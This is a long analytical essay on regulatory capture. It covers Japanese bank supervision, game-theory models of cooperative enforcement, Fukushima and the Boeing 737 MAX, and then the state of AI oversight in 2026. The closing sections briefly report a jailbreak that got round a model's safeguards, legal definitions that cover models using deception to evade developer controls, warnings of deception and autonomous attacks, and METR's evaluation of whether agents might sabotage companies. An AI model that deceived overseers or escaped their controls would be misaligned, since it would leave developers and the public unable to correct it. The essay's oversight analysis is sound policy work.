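The plan's stricter treatment of tax savings soon affected Resona, one of the major banks. A bank that has lost money can expect to pay less tax once it makes profits again, and Japanese banks counted these future savings as capital, even though they depended on the profits coming. Resona had lost money for three accounting periods in a row, so its auditors let it count only three years of expected savings instead of the maximum of five. By Kamikawa's figures, its capital ratio was then 2.3%, below the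 4% minimum for domestic banks.

In May 2003 the government put 1.96 trillion yen into Resona and replaced its managers, but let the shareholders keep their shares. Resona would have been insolvent if its auditors had not let it count any expected tax savings as capital. Kamikawa criticises the agency for accepting the auditors' judgement without assessing the bank's assets itself. Bank shares then rose sharply, he argues, because investors had learned that the government would protect shareholders. Six months later, the auditors of Ashikaga Bank, a regional bank, did not let it count any expected tax savings. The government nationalised it, and shares in its parent company became almost worthless. Although the capital rule looked precise, each bank's fate depended heavily on its auditors' forecast of its profits.

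The Financial Services Agency's *Normalization of the NPLs Problems of Major Banks* (2005) announced that the major banks' bad-loan ratio had fallen to 2.9% by March 2005, well below the target. Hanazaki and Horiuchi had been too pessimistic about the major banks. The Japan Times' *Regional banks turn profit, cut bad loan ratios* (2005) reported that regional banks had also improved, but that their ratios were still higher and the agency had never set them a numerical target.

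Kamikawa points out that bad loans fell partly because growing demand from abroad, especially China, revived many struggling companies, whose debts became normal loans again. But he credits the government with forcing banks to act before the recovery. Temporary upturns in 1996 and 1999–2000 had not reduced bad loans. Fear of nationalisation also led most major banks to raise capital themselves. Mizuho, for example, raised 1.08 trillion yen by selling preferred shares to its corporate borrowers. Only Resona and Ashikaga needed new public money after the plan began.

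### What the clean-up cost

Companies found it much harder to borrow during the crisis. In the third quarter of 1997, the share of companies that described banks as willing to lend exceeded the share that described them as unwilling by 14 percentage points. Two quarters later, it was 19 points smaller. Himino cites an estimate by the economists Motonishi and Yoshikawa that the credit crunch reduced economic growth by 1.6 percentage points. Corporate bankruptcies rose from 15,000 in 1996 to 19,000 in 1998. The reforms were only partly responsible, because most of this drop in lending came before the new agency opened, when banks were failing and the government was raising taxes. But the trial of prompt corrective action had given banks another reason to cut lending, and Himino adds that the new regulators' repeated promises to end forbearance intimidated bankers.

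The agency's methods also caused resentment. Kamikawa calls its inspections of the major banks "arbitrary and heavy-handed". His main example is UFJ, which tried to obstruct an inspection in 2003. The next year inspectors were extremely strict with the bank and made it set aside huge reserves, and it had to merge with a rival, Mitsubishi Tokyo, to avoid bankruptcy. Other financial institutions saw this as punishment for UFJ's resistance. A supervisor can hardly ignore obstruction, but banks had reason to complain if the severity of an inspection depended on how well they had behaved.

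From 2005 the agency also punished insurers severely for failing to pay claims, and some firms began to call it the "Financial Punishment Agency". Some complained that it had drafted a 2006 law on selling financial products without listening to them, and that its officials no longer understood how firms sold them. The firms had an interest in looser rules, but their complaint was plausible, because officials who avoid bankers to escape improper influence also lose information. Kamikawa attributes the agency's strictness mainly to the Japanese media and public, who habitually blame the government whenever a business scandal breaks. He does not think the agency simply wanted power.

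### Back to dialogue

The agency started to change course in 2007 with a policy of "better regulation". Yamori and colleagues describe it as a mixture of detailed rules and broad principles, with more communication with banks and more reliance on banks' own efforts. Inspectors graded each bank from A to D on ten points, and a bank with good grades could expect lighter inspections. They warn that detailed rules can stop banks from thinking for themselves, but that broad principles can bring back the unclear official discretion that the reforms were meant to end.

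During the global financial crisis of 2008, the agency relaxed its inspection standards considerably and urged banks to lend more to small companies. Kamikawa attributes this to pressure from politicians. The ministry had faced such pressure too, so moving supervision to a new agency had not removed it.

Nobuchika Mori, who headed the agency from 2015 to 2018, moved it further towards dialogue with banks. He wanted supervisors to discuss a bank's business model and future profits with its managers, as well as check its loan files. In July 2018 the agency abolished its separate inspection bureau, and in December 2019 it withdrew the inspection manual, a checklist that had guided its inspectors since 1999. The agency had come to believe that banks followed the manual mechanically and paid too much attention to collateral and past results. Banks gained more freedom in how they estimated future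 losses, which made their figures harder to compare.

Mori had publicly praised Suruga Bank, an unusually profitable regional bank southwest of Tokyo, as an example for others. Much of its profit came from lending to individuals who bought shared rental housing as an investment. A company that ran many of these houses had guaranteed the owners a fixed rent. It stopped paying in January 2018, and many owners could not repay their loans. That September an outside committee reported that falsified documents, including records of borrowers' savings, were widespread in the bank's property lending and that many employees were involved. In October the agency ordered the bank to stop making new property investment loans for six months.

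The Suruga case suggests that a supervisor can mistake high profits for good management when they come from loans the bank should never have made. It is weak evidence of capture, because there is no sign that Suruga bought Mori's praise. Detailed checks of loan files might have exposed the false documents earlier, but the agency still had its inspection manual when the bank made these loans. The agency kept its new approach after the scandal. It remains separate from the Ministry of Finance and supervises banks, insurers and securities firms together. In 2025 it announced plans to split its supervision bureau in 2026, with one bureau for banks and securities firms and another for insurers and asset managers.

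### Hospitality and second careers

Officials who meet bankers today follow much stricter rules than their predecessors in the ministry did. After the scandals of the 1990s, the Diet passed a public service ethics law in 1999, which took effect in April 2000. The accompanying code bars officials from accepting gifts or entertainment from businesses they regulate, and from playing golf with them even if the officials pay their own share. The rules restrict favours, but officials can still meet bankers to gather information, and can eat with them if they pay for themselves.

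Controls on amakudari took longer. For decades, officials who had left within the past two years had needed approval to join a company closely connected with their recent work, but ministries could still arrange the jobs. In 2007 the Diet banned ministries from finding jobs for their officials and restricted serving officials from looking for work at firms they dealt with. It also banned former officials from lobbying their old offices on behalf of a new employer for two years after leaving. The ban on arranging jobs addressed the central part of the old system, since the ministry had commonly placed its senior officials itself. But the same law abolished the two-year approval requirement, so a retired official who finds a job independently can join a bank without a general waiting period.

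The practice faded slowly. Global Finance's *Concordia Shakeup Part Of Sea Change In Japanese Governance* reports that Concordia, the group that owns the Bank of Yokohama, did not decide to remove two former finance ministry officials and put career bankers in charge until Shinzo Abe was prime minister, between 2012 and 2020. In 2017 a government commission found that the education ministry had been evading the ban on arranging jobs, partly by using a retired official as a go-between. The 2007 rules remain the basis of the system in 2026, and there is still no general waiting period.

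## When does close cooperation hide danger, and when does it bring danger to light?

Japan's bank supervisors moved closer to the banks again after 2007, less than a decade after close ties to banks had disgraced the Ministry of Finance. Whether this closeness is dangerous depends on what a firm gains by being honest with its regulator, and on what officials gain by acting on what they learn. Game theory offers some answers, which can be checked against cases from nursing homes, nuclear power and aviation.

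### A game between a factory and an agency

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) imagines a factory and a pollution agency that each make a choice every year. The factory can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The agency can be flexible and accept a cheaper method that works, or be strict and insist on every rule. Neither knows what the other has chosen until the year is over.

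| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | 100 tons removed, factory pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, factory pays $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons removed, factory pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, factory pays $3 million |

The table draws on two real cases from California. In one district, a firm persuaded the agency to let it change its production process instead of installing a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The change cut emissions more than a scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz estimated rough figures for these two outcomes and invented the other two, in which one side takes advantage of the other.

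In any single year, the factory and the agency face a prisoner's dilemma. The factory saves $1 million by evading, whether the agency is flexible or strict, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the factory does. So neither cooperates, and they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

Repetition can solve it. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat: it starts out flexible, and from then on is strict with any factory that evaded the year before and flexible with any that complied. Suppose also that the factory values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, which Scholz considers realistic for an industrial company. The factory's total costs in today's money are then:

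- *if it always complies:* 2 / (1 − 0.8) = $10 million;
- *if it always evades:* 1 + (0.8 × 3) / (1 − 0.8) = $13 million;
- *if it evades every other year:* (1 + 0.8 × 4) / (1 − 0.8²) = about $11.7 million.

Complying costs the least, so even a factory that cares only about money has reason to do it. The agency also gains, because it removes 100 tons a year instead of the 75 it would remove by being strict with everyone, and it spends less on inspections and lawsuits.

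The result depends on how much the factory cares about the future. Call the value today of a dollar next year *w*. Call the factory's payoffs *t* when it evades a flexible agency, *r* when both cooperate, *p* when both fight, and *s* when it complies but the agency is strict. Cooperation pays if

*w* > the larger of (*t* − *r*) / (*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*) / (*t* − *p*).

With the payoffs in the table, both fractions equal 0.5, so a factory that values next year's dollar at 80 cents will comply, and one that values it at 40 cents will cheat.

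Tit for tat works partly because the agency forgives firms that start complying again. Permanently blacklisting offenders would frighten honest firms into staying honest but give past offenders no reason to improve. The agency also has to punish. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles guessed that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always break it, and the other 75% would obey only if they believed the government would punish the 5%.

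Heavier fines don't necessarily help, because a firm compares what it would pay if it cooperated with what it would pay if it did not. A fine that applied equally to every firm would have no effect on the required *w*. In another of Scholz's examples, penalties that are lower for compliant firms and for firms under flexible enforcement cut it from 0.67 to 0.24.

### What breaks the bargain

Slow detection is one danger. If the agency needs two years to find out what a factory did, the factory discounts the punishment twice, and Scholz's *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same method, a four-year delay lowers it to about 0.41, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A regulator can therefore be friendly to firms only if it can quickly find out when they are taking advantage of it. California's dairy inspectorate, with one inspector for every 63 sites, had a far better chance of this than the American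 workplace safety agency, which had one for every 1,515.

A firm close to bankruptcy may cheat even if it would be caught quickly, because it has little future business to lose. This is a problem for bank supervisors, who most need honest reports from the banks in the worst trouble.

The agency's incentives can also break the bargain. Suppose the industry rewards a flexible agency with political support that the agency values as much as 26 tons of pollution removed. Being flexible with an evasive factory is then worth 76 to the agency, compared with 75 for being strict, and being flexible with an honest factory is worth 126, compared with 125. The agency is therefore flexible whatever the factory does, so the factory evades every year and pays $1 million. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture. It can happen even when the agency still cares about pollution, as long as it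 cares slightly more about its political support.

Scholz's game leaves out some things that mattered in Japan. In it, the agency takes the rules as given and firms mostly act separately, although he notes that a well-organised industry could bargain with its own specialised regulator for a lower standard. He also assumes that the agency eventually learns what the firm did. His figures show that cooperation can beat strict enforcement, but they don't show how often it does.

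### Why the same conditions invite capture

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that cooperation and corruption both need repeated contact. They use evidence from the Australian study that identified the "Benign Big Guns". Agencies in that study were more likely to cooperate with firms if they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. These conditions lead both sides to expect further dealings, as Scholz's game requires. They also give an official and a company time to sound each other out, and then to profit from a corrupt bargain for years. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that police corruption is more likely in squads that deal constantly with gambling and prostitution than in those that investigate murders.

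The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors, giving them less discretion or making them cover several industries, therefore also make cooperation harder. Japan's finance ministry had the disadvantages of both rotation and close ties, because its heads of inspection moved on too quickly to learn much, while the banks' MOF-tan maintained the industry's ties with the ministry.

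Ayres and Braithwaite do not want regulators to ignore the industry's interests altogether. In their model, a regulator's payoff is a weighted average:

*regulator's payoff* = (1 − *a*) × *public's payoff* + *a* × *firm's payoff*,

where *a* measures how far the firm has won the regulator over. Some invented scores show how it works. Suppose that the public and the firm each score 4 when regulator and firm cooperate and 2 when they fight. A side that exploits the other scores 5, and the exploited side scores 0.

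If *a* is zero, the regulator is tempted to be strict with an honest firm, since that is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4. If *a* is 0.3, strictness is worth only 3.5, so the regulator leaves the honest firm alone. It still punishes a dishonest firm, because a fight is worth 2 and tolerating the cheating is worth 1.5. But if *a* rises to 0.5, tolerating the cheating is worth 2.5, and the firm can cheat unpunished. With these scores, a regulator does best for everyone when it gives the firm's interests a weight between 20% and 40%. Other scores may produce no such range, and even if one exists, a firm that can buy some sympathy has reason to buy more.

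### Adding a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is *tripartism*, which adds a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and firm. The group has the right to see all the regulator's information, take part in negotiations, and sue or prosecute the firm if the regulator will not. A trade union's safety representative, for example, could accompany the government inspector around a factory, question the managers afterwards, read the report, and go to court if the inspector let a dangerous machine keep running. Most Australian states had moved in this direction on workplace safety by the time the book appeared.

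Capture becomes more expensive when public-interest groups have the right to sue. Suppose cheating would save a firm $1 million, and winning over any one organisation costs $300,000. If the firm has to win over only the regulator, it gains $700,000. If three public-interest groups can also take it to court, winning over all four organisations costs $1.2 million, which is more than the cheating would save. The plan would also fail if the firm could not win over one of the groups.

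A firm might capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the group's members could vote out leaders who betrayed them, or a rival group could replace it, provided that members and rivals can see what the leaders agreed to. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposal is unlikely to serve the general welfare.

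Groups may also be too aggressive. A later study by Scholz of workplace safety in 34 American states found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may itself lead to complaints. They also argue that secrecy encourages aggression, because a group that cannot tell an honest firm from a cheat cannot play tit for tat and does best to attack whenever it can. Their reply is plausible, but they acknowledge that their case for tripartism is purely theoretical.

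Banking raises a more serious difficulty, because depositors might start a run if a public-interest group learned that a bank was weak and took the regulator to court over it. Suzuki calls the harm from admitting trouble in public an "audience effect". In 1995 the ministry raised its published estimate of bad loans from about 13 trillion yen to about 40 trillion, mainly by counting more kinds of loan and more lenders. Suzuki considers the disclosure reasonable in itself, but thinks it made people distrust the ministry and the financial system because it was so sudden. But it was sudden only because the ministry's earlier published figures were so low. Giving outsiders full information is easier where no run is possible, as in a factory or on a building site. Outside evaluators of AI models are also third parties, although they have no power to enforce.

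### Why an official waits

A regulator may know about a danger and still do nothing. Suppose dealing with a problem now costs society 10. Waiting costs nothing if conditions recover, but 40 if they do not. If *q* is the chance of recovery, the expected cost of waiting is 40 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 10 only when *q* is above 75%.

Now suppose the official in charge bears the full loss from acting, in angry bankers and bad headlines, but will have moved to another post before the outcome is known. If things go wrong, a successor will take half of the blame. The official's expected loss from waiting is then 20 × (1 − *q*), so waiting looks better than acting whenever *q* is above 50%. At a 60% chance of recovery, the expected loss from waiting is 16 for society but only 8 for the official, while the loss from acting is 10 for both.

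Reputation can widen this gap. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor studied a regulator that knows its own ability better than the public does. Closing a bank suggests to outsiders that the regulator supervised it badly, so a regulator that wants to look competent may keep a bank open when closing it would be better for taxpayers. In the example, suppose that acting damages the official's reputation by a further 5. The official's total loss from acting now is then 15, and waiting looks better whenever the chance of recovery is above 25%. In a later note, *Bank regulation and banking stability* (2014), Boot and Thakor observe that regulators have since gained more ways to deal with troubled banks, which makes this conflict of interest more complicated to control.

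Delay of this kind can sometimes serve the public. According to *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013), one bank's failure can make depositors doubt the regulator's competence. They may then withdraw money from other banks it supervises, even those with no financial links to the failed bank. Secretly sparing a failing bank can therefore be the best policy for society. Openness makes people more confident beforehand, but leaves the regulator less able to stop a panic. The argument supports the Japanese ministry's fear of a run, but it does not justify waiting for years. In the example, waiting makes sense only while recovery is likely, and a regulator that waits in secret has nobody to tell it when recovery has become less likely.

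### Nursing-home inspectors

If capture comes from officials' ties to an industry, inspectors with such ties should be more lenient. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tested this on Australian nursing-home inspectors. They found three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with particular homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector could have one without the others.

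Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. A past job in the industry did not predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job there did. However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers did much to explain how tough their enforcement was. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture is a problem of particular situations, not a fixed trait that people carry from job to job, and that restricting movement between the industry and the agency would be a mistake.

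This evidence counts against judging an agency by its staff's CVs. But tougher inspectors were more likely to leave, so an agency can become more lenient even if no individual inspector does. Nursing-home inspectors also work in a very different setting from a finance ministry official who has a regional bank presidency lined up, so the result may not apply to amakudari.

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of nursing homes and compared their answers with how well the homes met official standards. They found some evidence that homes complied better when executives thought inspectors were likely to detect violations. The expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. The regulators had only a narrow range of penalties, so the study cannot show that tougher ones would fail, but it supports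 the idea that a cooperative regulator needs to be good at detecting problems.

### Fukushima: advice that nobody had to follow

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

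Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident, and it held 900 hours of hearings. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission also concluded that the regulatory agency's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture (*A manmade accident*, Nuclear Engineering International).

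The regulators knew that the plant needed reinforcement to meet new guidelines but, in a passage of the report that Scientific American quotes, they stated that "action should be taken autonomously by the operator". The agency had recommended other improvements without requiring them, and World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* notes that TEPCO had not made them by the time of the tsunami. The commission also found that both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. The agency used persuasion without the escalating penalties in Braithwaite's pyramid, so TEPCO could reject its advice year after year and face only more advice.

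Close ties to TEPCO did not even ensure that the agency heard everything. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which the company had prepared for waves of 5.7 metres. TEPCO gave the agency this result on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

People inside the industry also had reason to keep quiet. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the government that the company was hiding damage. Officials passed the engineer's name to TEPCO, so anyone else thinking of reporting a fault could see that the regulator would not protect them. The public did not learn of the falsified records until 2002.

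The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, attributed the failures to features of Japanese culture. That explanation is hard to test and offers little guidance on what to change. American aviation is a useful check on it because the same country, and even the same agency, produced both one of the best-known successes of cooperative regulation and one of its worst failures.

### Pilots who report to NASA

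In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report such mistakes and promising not to punish most of them. Many pilots did not trust the promise, because the FAA could take away their licences. So in 1976 the space agency, NASA, took over receiving the reports. NASA has experts in aviation but no power to punish pilots.

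A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or sees a hazard can send NASA a report. Analysts read it, call the person if anything is unclear, then remove names and other identifying details. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and put many reports in a public database. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can record the violation, but it will not fine pilots or suspend their licences if they reported to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

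In Scholz's terms, the programme lowers the risk of being honest without making it safe to cheat. Pilots who report an honest mistake lose nothing and gain some protection, but the FAA can still investigate and punish violations it finds for itself. The programme also removes the official's temptation to wait, at least where reports come in, because NASA's analysts did not certify the aircraft or license the pilot and so do not look bad when a problem comes to light.

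NASA has received well over a million reports, so people clearly use the programme, but it is much harder to say how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, and American flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The programme is also better at revealing mistakes that pilots can see than flaws in a design that only the manufacturer understands.

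### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and it has long let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, manufacturers select and manage these employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was faulty. Key FAA officials did not know about the change, and one of them agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing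 it would almost never operate.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew older 737s required simulator training for the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

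Delegation gave the FAA access to the Boeing employees who knew most about the aircraft. These employees worked on the FAA's behalf and might have raised the alarm, but speaking up was risky because Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. A congressional investigation found a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

In October 2018 MCAS brought down a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason, killing another 157. The FAA may have reasoned that the risk over a few months was small, but grounding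 the MAX would also have meant admitting that it had certified an unsafe aircraft. Boot and Thakor's theory describes this situation, although it cannot show what officials were thinking.

NASA's programme had picked up part of the problem. In November 2018 an American captain complained in a report that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report went into the public database but changed nothing before the second crash. A reporting channel can reveal a danger, but someone with authority has to act on it.

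### Conditions under which cooperation hides danger

Close cooperation is most likely to hide danger when:

- **The regulator relies on the firm to reveal its own cheating.** The FAA learned how powerful MCAS had become only after people had died.
- **Reporting a problem puts the informant at risk.** Japanese officials gave TEPCO the name of the engineer who had reported it, whereas NASA removes pilots' names.
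- **Firms can ignore advice without consequences.** Japan's nuclear agency recommended improvements at Fukushima and did not escalate when TEPCO failed to make them.
- **The regulator has other reasons to keep the industry happy.** The nuclear agency belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.
- **Officials would be blamed for acting and will be gone before the cost of waiting appears.** Japan's finance ministry moved its officials on every year or two while the banks' losses grew.
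- **No outsider can see the evidence and force a decision.** Banks and the ministry settled the accounts in private each spring, and depositors had no way to challenge them.

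## How far does AI oversight depend on the developers' cooperation?

The leading frontier developers are American, and as of December 2026 the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Federal officials normally see a new model before its release only if its developer agrees. The European Union and a few American states require developers to disclose some information, but even there the developers do most of the testing and write most of the reports.

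### The American framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, which the government published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It set out how the framework should work:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
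2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a licence or permit requirement. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of an earlier draft. Trump had planned to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The firm accepts that some may disagree with the review's 30-day length, but considers a voluntary framework a workable start.

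The White House announced in early August that its framework for testing AI models was ready, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

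Outsiders therefore cannot check which developers take part, how hard the tests are or whether any model has done badly. The framework also has gaps that outsiders can see. The classified tests cover cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in some other way without counting as "covered". Officials also exempted open models, which anyone can download and modify, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

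### Powers borrowed from other laws

Federal officials can still put heavy pressure on a developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic shut off access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Commerce Department had placed them under export controls. According to the technology writer Mike Masnick, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved each partner.

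Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the programme amounts to "soft compliance", because companies can call it voluntary but have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models.

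The episode shows that the government is willing to use a drastic power, unlike the Australian agencies that Braithwaite called "Benign Big Guns". But export controls are better for stopping a release than for finding out what a developer knows about its models. In Masnick's account, officials acted because a company told them about the problem, so even this use of compulsion began with volunteered information.

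Outsiders also found it hard to tell what rule, if any, Anthropic had broken. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria for assessing models and its grounds for the export controls. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Yicai found that no single department or official was in charge. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were jointly leading the work.

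### Government testers with no right of access

The American government's specialist AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. No law required the companies to sign. The centre can publish its findings, and in late 2024 it and its British counterpart released the results of tests on models from both companies. It needs no agreement to test open models, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

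The centre's position within the government is also uncertain. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, has no legal right to examine a model either. It has tested many frontier models by agreement, and in the summer of 2026 it published results and warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In December Anthropic told a parliamentary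 committee that it valued its work with the institute and looked forward to continuing it, but developers still decide which models the institute tests.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, takes a voluntary approach. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate AI policy, and it requires companies to try to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice, but the act contains no penalties. Guidance was also the finance ministry's main tool for supervising banks. Banks followed it largely because the ministry could refuse them new branches, and the AI act gives officials no comparable power over companies.

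### Laws that require disclosure

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025 it has required developers to document how they built their general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

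In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model's risks before putting it on the market. The developer has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where they help others to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is optional, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, still has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way that it meets its legal duties. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it can still investigate a developer that refuses to cooperate.

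In the United States, state legislatures have acted in place of Congress. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

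New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish a framework, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has already opened registration for developers, and a new office created by the act will oversee them. The office is in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

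| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
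| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The state fines are small for the largest companies. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, California's maximum fine would be 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be 3%, or $1.5 billion. California's law may matter less for its fines than for making some false statements about risk unlawful. Before 2026, a company's published safety framework was only a promise, but ignoring it is now illegal.

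The state laws leave much to the developer's judgement. Under SB 53, a company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if the model used it to get round the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that a serious hacking incident in which nobody was hurt falls outside both definitions.

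### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much of the most detailed public evidence about frontier developers comes from third-party evaluators. These organisations, which are neither developers nor governments, test models or review developers' safety claims. One of the best known is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also assists Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office.

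In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with four AI developers to find out whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Except where the report noted otherwise, they held back nothing else important to its conclusions.

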